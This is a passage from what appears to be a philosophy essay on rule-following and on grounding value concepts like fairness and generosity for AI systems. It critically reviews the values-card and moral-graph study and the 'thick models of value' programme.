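Saul Kripke gave the best-known version in 1982, in a book on Ludwig Wittgenstein. In his example, someone has never added a number as large as 57. All their sums fit addition, but they also fit "quaddition", which matches addition when both numbers are below 57 and otherwise gives 5. When they work out 68 + 57, their past answers don't show whether they should say 125 or 5. Kripke's sceptic claims that nothing else about the person settles it either, because any rule they recite to themselves also needs interpreting.

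Even without the sceptic, there is a serious practical problem, because labelled examples alone don't determine how to label new cases. If ten yes-or-no features describe each case, there are 1,024 possible cases. Suppose people have labelled 1,000 of them "fair" or "unfair". There are $2^{24}$ ways to label the remaining 24, so almost 17 million rules fit every example. Each unlabelled case is "fair" under half of these rules and "unfair" under the other half.

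Learning algorithms avoid this by assuming from the start that most of the rules are false. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues prove that a few well-chosen comparisons are enough, but only if the true score is a weighted sum of known features. With ten features, eleven trajectories would then be enough. This assumption rules out more rules than the examples do, and the examples can't justify it.

The usual reply, which Kripke also attributes to Wittgenstein, appeals to shared practice. A teacher would correct a child who answered 5, and if someone keeps giving odd answers, others stop treating them as able to add. Value words work similarly. When uHelp's imagined designers blocked volunteers whom nobody had chosen, they would have learned from complaints that their rule wasn't what people meant.

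But corrections are also finite. They work among people partly because people tend to find the same next step natural. A program may not share these tendencies, so it may need correcting where no child would go wrong. Croom's *Thick Concepts, Non-Cognitivism, and Wittgenstein's Rule-Following Considerations* explains that McDowell relied on the same ideas about rules. McDowell, too, held that being able to go on correctly depends on taking part in a practice.

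### Sorting cases in one domain

A designer can concede much of this and still defend groundings, by claiming less for them. A grounding doesn't have to define the word. It only has to give the right verdict on the cases that a system will meet:

$$g(x) = v(x) \quad \text{for every } x \in D,$$

where $g(x)$ is the grounding's verdict, $v(x)$ is the verdict of people who understand the word, and $D$ is the domain.

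Moore's argument doesn't affect this claim, because the formula can match people's verdicts without meaning the same as "fair". Shapelessness doesn't rule it out either, because shapelessness concerns all actual and possible cases, and a small part of a shapeless collection can have a simple pattern. If the 24 unlabelled cases never arise, it doesn't matter which of the 17 million rules the program follows.

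The defence assumes that people agree on the verdicts in $D$, an assumption that fails for contested concepts. It also assumes that someone will notice when the system leaves the domain.

A charity could ground "generous" in the share of monthly income that a person gives. Irene earns €2,000 a month and gives €100, which is 5%. Tomás earns €10,000 and gives €200, which is 2%. Most people would probably agree that Irene is more generous, so the formula works in this case.

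Then the charity starts accepting volunteers and uses the same score to decide whom to thank. Rosa gives 20 hours a week and no money. Her score is 0, the same as someone who gives nothing. The program doesn't report an error, because 0 is a valid score.

The designers could count each hour at the person's usual wage. A lawyer who earns €200 an hour, works 40 hours a week and volunteers for one hour would give 200/8,000, or 2.5%. A cleaner who earns €12 an hour, works the same week and volunteers for ten hours would give 120/480, or 25%. This looks right, because the wages cancel out and only the share of time remains. But Rosa has no wage, so she still has no sensible score. Someone who spends an evening listening to a grieving neighbour also has no sensible score if no one records it.

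To repair the formula, the designers have to ask what the share of income was meant to measure, which was presumably how much people give up for others out of what they have. That answer comes from understanding generosity, not from the formula, so someone who knew only the formula couldn't extend it. McDowell's outsider could therefore run the donation drive well but wouldn't know what to do about Rosa.

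Recording the reason for a rule can help adapt it to new places. Kim and colleagues discuss a driver who joins a busy road without waiting for a gap. This is dangerous where nobody expects it, but can be acceptable where other drivers make allowances. A car that grounded "considerate driving" in waiting for a gap would be wrong in such places. The principle behind the rule, to choose the option with the best expected results for everyone, still applies there, since only drivers' expectations are different.

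### Values as what people attend to

Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, define a value by what a person pays attention to when making a choice, rather than starting from features of the world. They follow the philosopher Charles Taylor in excluding whatever is merely a means to an end. Someone choosing a restaurant for a reunion with a close friend may look for one that is open and allows an intimate conversation, but only the intimacy reflects a value.

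A *values card* lists several such criteria that people use together. "Honesty" becomes at least three cards, one about matching claims to the strength of the evidence, one about avoiding misunderstandings, and one about speaking in a way that feels true to oneself. Two people who say they value honesty can use the cards to find out whether they mean the same thing.

Klingefjord and colleagues tried this with 500 Americans, chosen to be representative by age, sex and politics. GPT-4 interviewed each participant about one of three questions a user might ask a chatbot, such as a Christian girl's request for advice about an abortion, and wrote the participants' cards. It also wrote stories in which someone moves from one value to another, and participants judged whether that person had become wiser. When a majority said yes, the two values were linked. The result was a *moral graph* of 85 values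 and 100 links, which a program can use to look up the wisest value for a given context.

Most participants (89%) thought that their own value had ended up in a fair position. "Informed autonomy", the value expressed most often by women who had considered an abortion, also rose to the top of the ranking, although nobody had marked these women as experts. This is encouraging, but it is only one value, and only about 13 of the 60 relevant conversations produced it.

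The test of whether the cards apply to new situations is harder to interpret. Participants endorsed cards written for their own question 38.2% of the time and cards written for another question 38.3% of the time. Klingefjord and colleagues take this as a sign that the cards generalise. It could equally mean that the cards are too general to fit one situation better than another, which would be a problem for a method meant to give detailed guidance.

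The stories are a bigger weakness, because the researchers designed them to make each change of value look like a gain in wisdom, then asked participants whether it was one. They acknowledge that GPT-4's biases could affect the answers, and that results from Americans may not hold elsewhere. They had also not yet trained a model on the graph, so the study measures what people thought of the values, not how a system would behave.

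This approach doesn't require finding a neutral pattern, because the cards describe values from the point of view of someone who holds them. But a program can't check many of the criteria. One card for honesty, for example, mentions "a sense of settledness", which databases don't record. Attending to a value also doesn't guarantee achieving it. A manager can think carefully about everyone's needs and still produce an unfair rota.

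### Thick models of value

*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) places this method in a broader programme of "thick models of value". They object that preference rankings record what people choose but not why. A ranking that puts work before family is the same whether the person is ambitious or under pressure. Plain text, by contrast, is too open-ended. A model told to "be helpful" when a student asks for answers to a take-home exam could supply the answers, refuse, or explain the ideas.

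A thick model restricts what can count as a value, much as a grammar restricts what can count as a sentence. Edelman and colleagues describe four kinds of restriction:

- A value must have a certain subject or format, as on the values cards.
- It must be connected to real practices, such as a community's acceptance of a norm.
- It must pass a basic test of fitness, for example by remaining useful from many people's points of view.
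- It must improve on another value, for example by correcting an omission or showing how to balance two conflicting concerns.

The last kind would have helped the charity, because if its system had recorded that income share was a way to measure what people give up for others, Rosa's hours would have been a reason to revise the formula. The labels in Osman and d'Inverno's taxonomies already serve part of this purpose.

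Edelman and colleagues admit that the programme is "still mostly theoretical" and has few implementations. Their main worked example, the moral graph, isn't independent support for the programme, because all three of its inventors are core contributors to the new paper.

They also compare thick models to type systems, which stop programmers from mistakes such as adding a number to a name. A type checker applies its rules mechanically, but no mechanical test shows whether someone wants wealth for its own sake or as a means to something else. In the moral graph study, GPT-4 had to make that distinction during the interviews. The cards are also text that a model has to interpret. They leave less room for interpretation than "be helpful", but a designer still has to check the model's readings against the judgement of people who understand the value.
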